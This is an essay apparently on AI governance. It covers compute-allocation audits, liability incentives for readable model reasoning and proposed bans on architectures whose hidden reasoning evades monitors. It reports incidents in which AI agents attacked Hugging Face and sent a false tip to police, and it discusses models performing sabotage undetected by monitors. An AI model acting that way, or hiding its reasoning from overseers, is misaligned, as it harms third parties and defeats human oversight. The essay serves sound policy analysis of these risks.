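Governments could learn more by looking at how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computation in GPU-hours, with details of every job. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or research that makes models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify them.

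In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computation without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. A reader of these disclosures could tell whether the company had slowed down but not whether it had changed its design, because training an ordinary transformer and training a looped one both count as capabilities research.

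The private log would show more:

| Record | What an auditor could learn about the design |
|---|---|
| Code and datasets for a research job | The architecture, if the auditor reads the code |
| GPU-hours and number of tokens | Whether each token takes unusually long, which could mean loops or just a larger model |
| Stored conversations | Whether the model solves hard problems with less written reasoning than before, if the log includes the reasoning |
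| Links between jobs | Whether the company used a model to help develop its successor |

Dean and Larsen designed the log to measure the pace of research, so an auditor would need separate instructions to look for changes in architecture. A small change to the form would add the opaque serial depth of each trained model, though somebody would have to verify the number. The log would also omit the text of conversations with customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

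Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, researchers could mislabel their work, and a company could use computers outside the log. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. But 6 percent of 100,000 GPUs is 6,000, more than the 3,600 needed for the larger conversion estimated above, so an error that is acceptable for measuring a slowdown could hide a change of design.

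They recommend publishing the figures through a channel where false statements carry penalties, at first under California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. Executives liable for errors would also have a reason to check their staff's figures.

### The case for a legal limit

In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter make an accountability argument for readable AI reasoning. They open with that summer's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled* summarises their argument that readable reasoning makes deployment safer and helps investigators understand failures. They want companies to agree on a minimum level of monitorability and to advance capabilities only while monitoring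 remains intact. They add that "more aggressive policy responses might be necessary" because capabilities are advancing quickly and monitorability is declining.

That falls short of a specific ban, but the accountability argument can support one. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court has to know what the company could have noticed. The company is fairly clearly at fault if its model wrote down a plan and nobody read it, but if the model planned in vectors, the company can argue that nobody could have known.

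Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $200 million of damage, and a court would find the company at fault 60 percent of the time if the model's reasoning is readable and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The company's expected liability is $12 million with readable reasoning and $4 million without, so making the model harder to investigate cuts it by $8 million. A legislature could reverse this incentive by presuming fault when a company had chosen a design that can't be monitored. If the presumption raised the chance of being held liable to 90 percent, the expected liability for such a design would be $18 million, more than the $12 million with readable reasoning.

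A limit on unmonitorable models would not address every cause of the incidents. In another Lawfare article, summarised in Dog Shirt Daily's *Today’s Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time*, Satya Thallam argues that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened mainly because staff misconfigured the test environments, and he proposes mandatory incident reporting. If he is right, better security would have prevented more harm than a rule about reasoning, although investigators would still have needed the written record to learn what the agents were trying to do.

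### Should a rule name the architecture?

A law could either ban certain architectures or require a result and let developers decide how to achieve it. An online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, describes the difficulties of each approach.

It first proposes a rule about results, under which a company could use a model internally only if the model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when trying its best. The monitor could use written reasoning, interpretability tools or anything else the company uses in practice. A company whose model did not meet this standard could improve the monitor or go back to a more readable design.

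Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No* quotes Audrey Tang's view that lawmakers should regulate outcomes, because model versions change in weeks while the tests a community sets should last for years. Regulating outcomes avoids a danger familiar from reactor licensing, where detailed rules can keep better designs out.

One reply in the discussion is that testing results comes too late. By then the company has paid for the training run, and its staff want to release the model. They can dispute whether testers tried hard enough to make it misbehave, or add a little training and declare the problem fixed. Tests also look only for kinds of misbehaviour somebody has thought of, whereas written reasoning can reveal others.

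A harmful architecture might also look harmless at first. Suppose scores on problems solved without written reasoning rise by 4 points with each generation of ordinary models and by 6 with each generation of looped ones. Suppose also that the tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 5 points. The gap would be 2 points after one generation, 4 after two and 6 after three. By the time regulators had good evidence, the company would have spent three generations building tools and experience around the design.

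Rules about architecture avoid the delay because a regulator can apply them before training starts. They work best for extreme cases, such as models whose hidden chain of computation can grow without limit. One contributor points out that a ban on these models has a precise mathematical definition. By OpenAI's account, Astra is far from being such a model, so the ban would not prevent gradual increases in depth. It would also miss ordinary transformers that become harder to monitor through scale and training.

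Combining the two rules looks more workable than using either alone. Regulators could prohibit unlimited hidden reasoning in the most capable models before training, require a monitorability test before internal use, and review the prohibition every few years to check that it is still needed. There could still be disputes over how the test measures monitorability.

### Would developers move abroad?

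A company could not escape every rule by moving its headquarters, because the EU's duties apply to models sold in Europe wherever the developer trained them. The company would also have to find chips and electricity in its new country. But it could use an unreadable model for its own research there and sell only the products of that research, which might never need approval as AI models.

Foreign competitors are a more serious difficulty. A developer outside the rule can publish a model's parameters for people to download without a regulator's approval. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls, stronger security and action against distillation. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by four to seven months in hacking, so a 60- to 90-day delay would use up a large part of the lead but probably not all of it. Permanently sacrificing efficiency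 would be harder to sustain.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue, in another article that Dog Shirt Daily summarises, that China will agree to slow its AI development only if the United States gives up its chip restrictions. They accept that China might then catch up. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the restrictions while cooperating with China on safety. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the United States would have to choose between keeping its control over chips and gaining a partner that might help enforce a shared rule on AI designs. Such a rule would also need inspectors in both countries who could examine the models, because neither government could tell from the other's chip use whether its developers had kept their models' reasoning readable.
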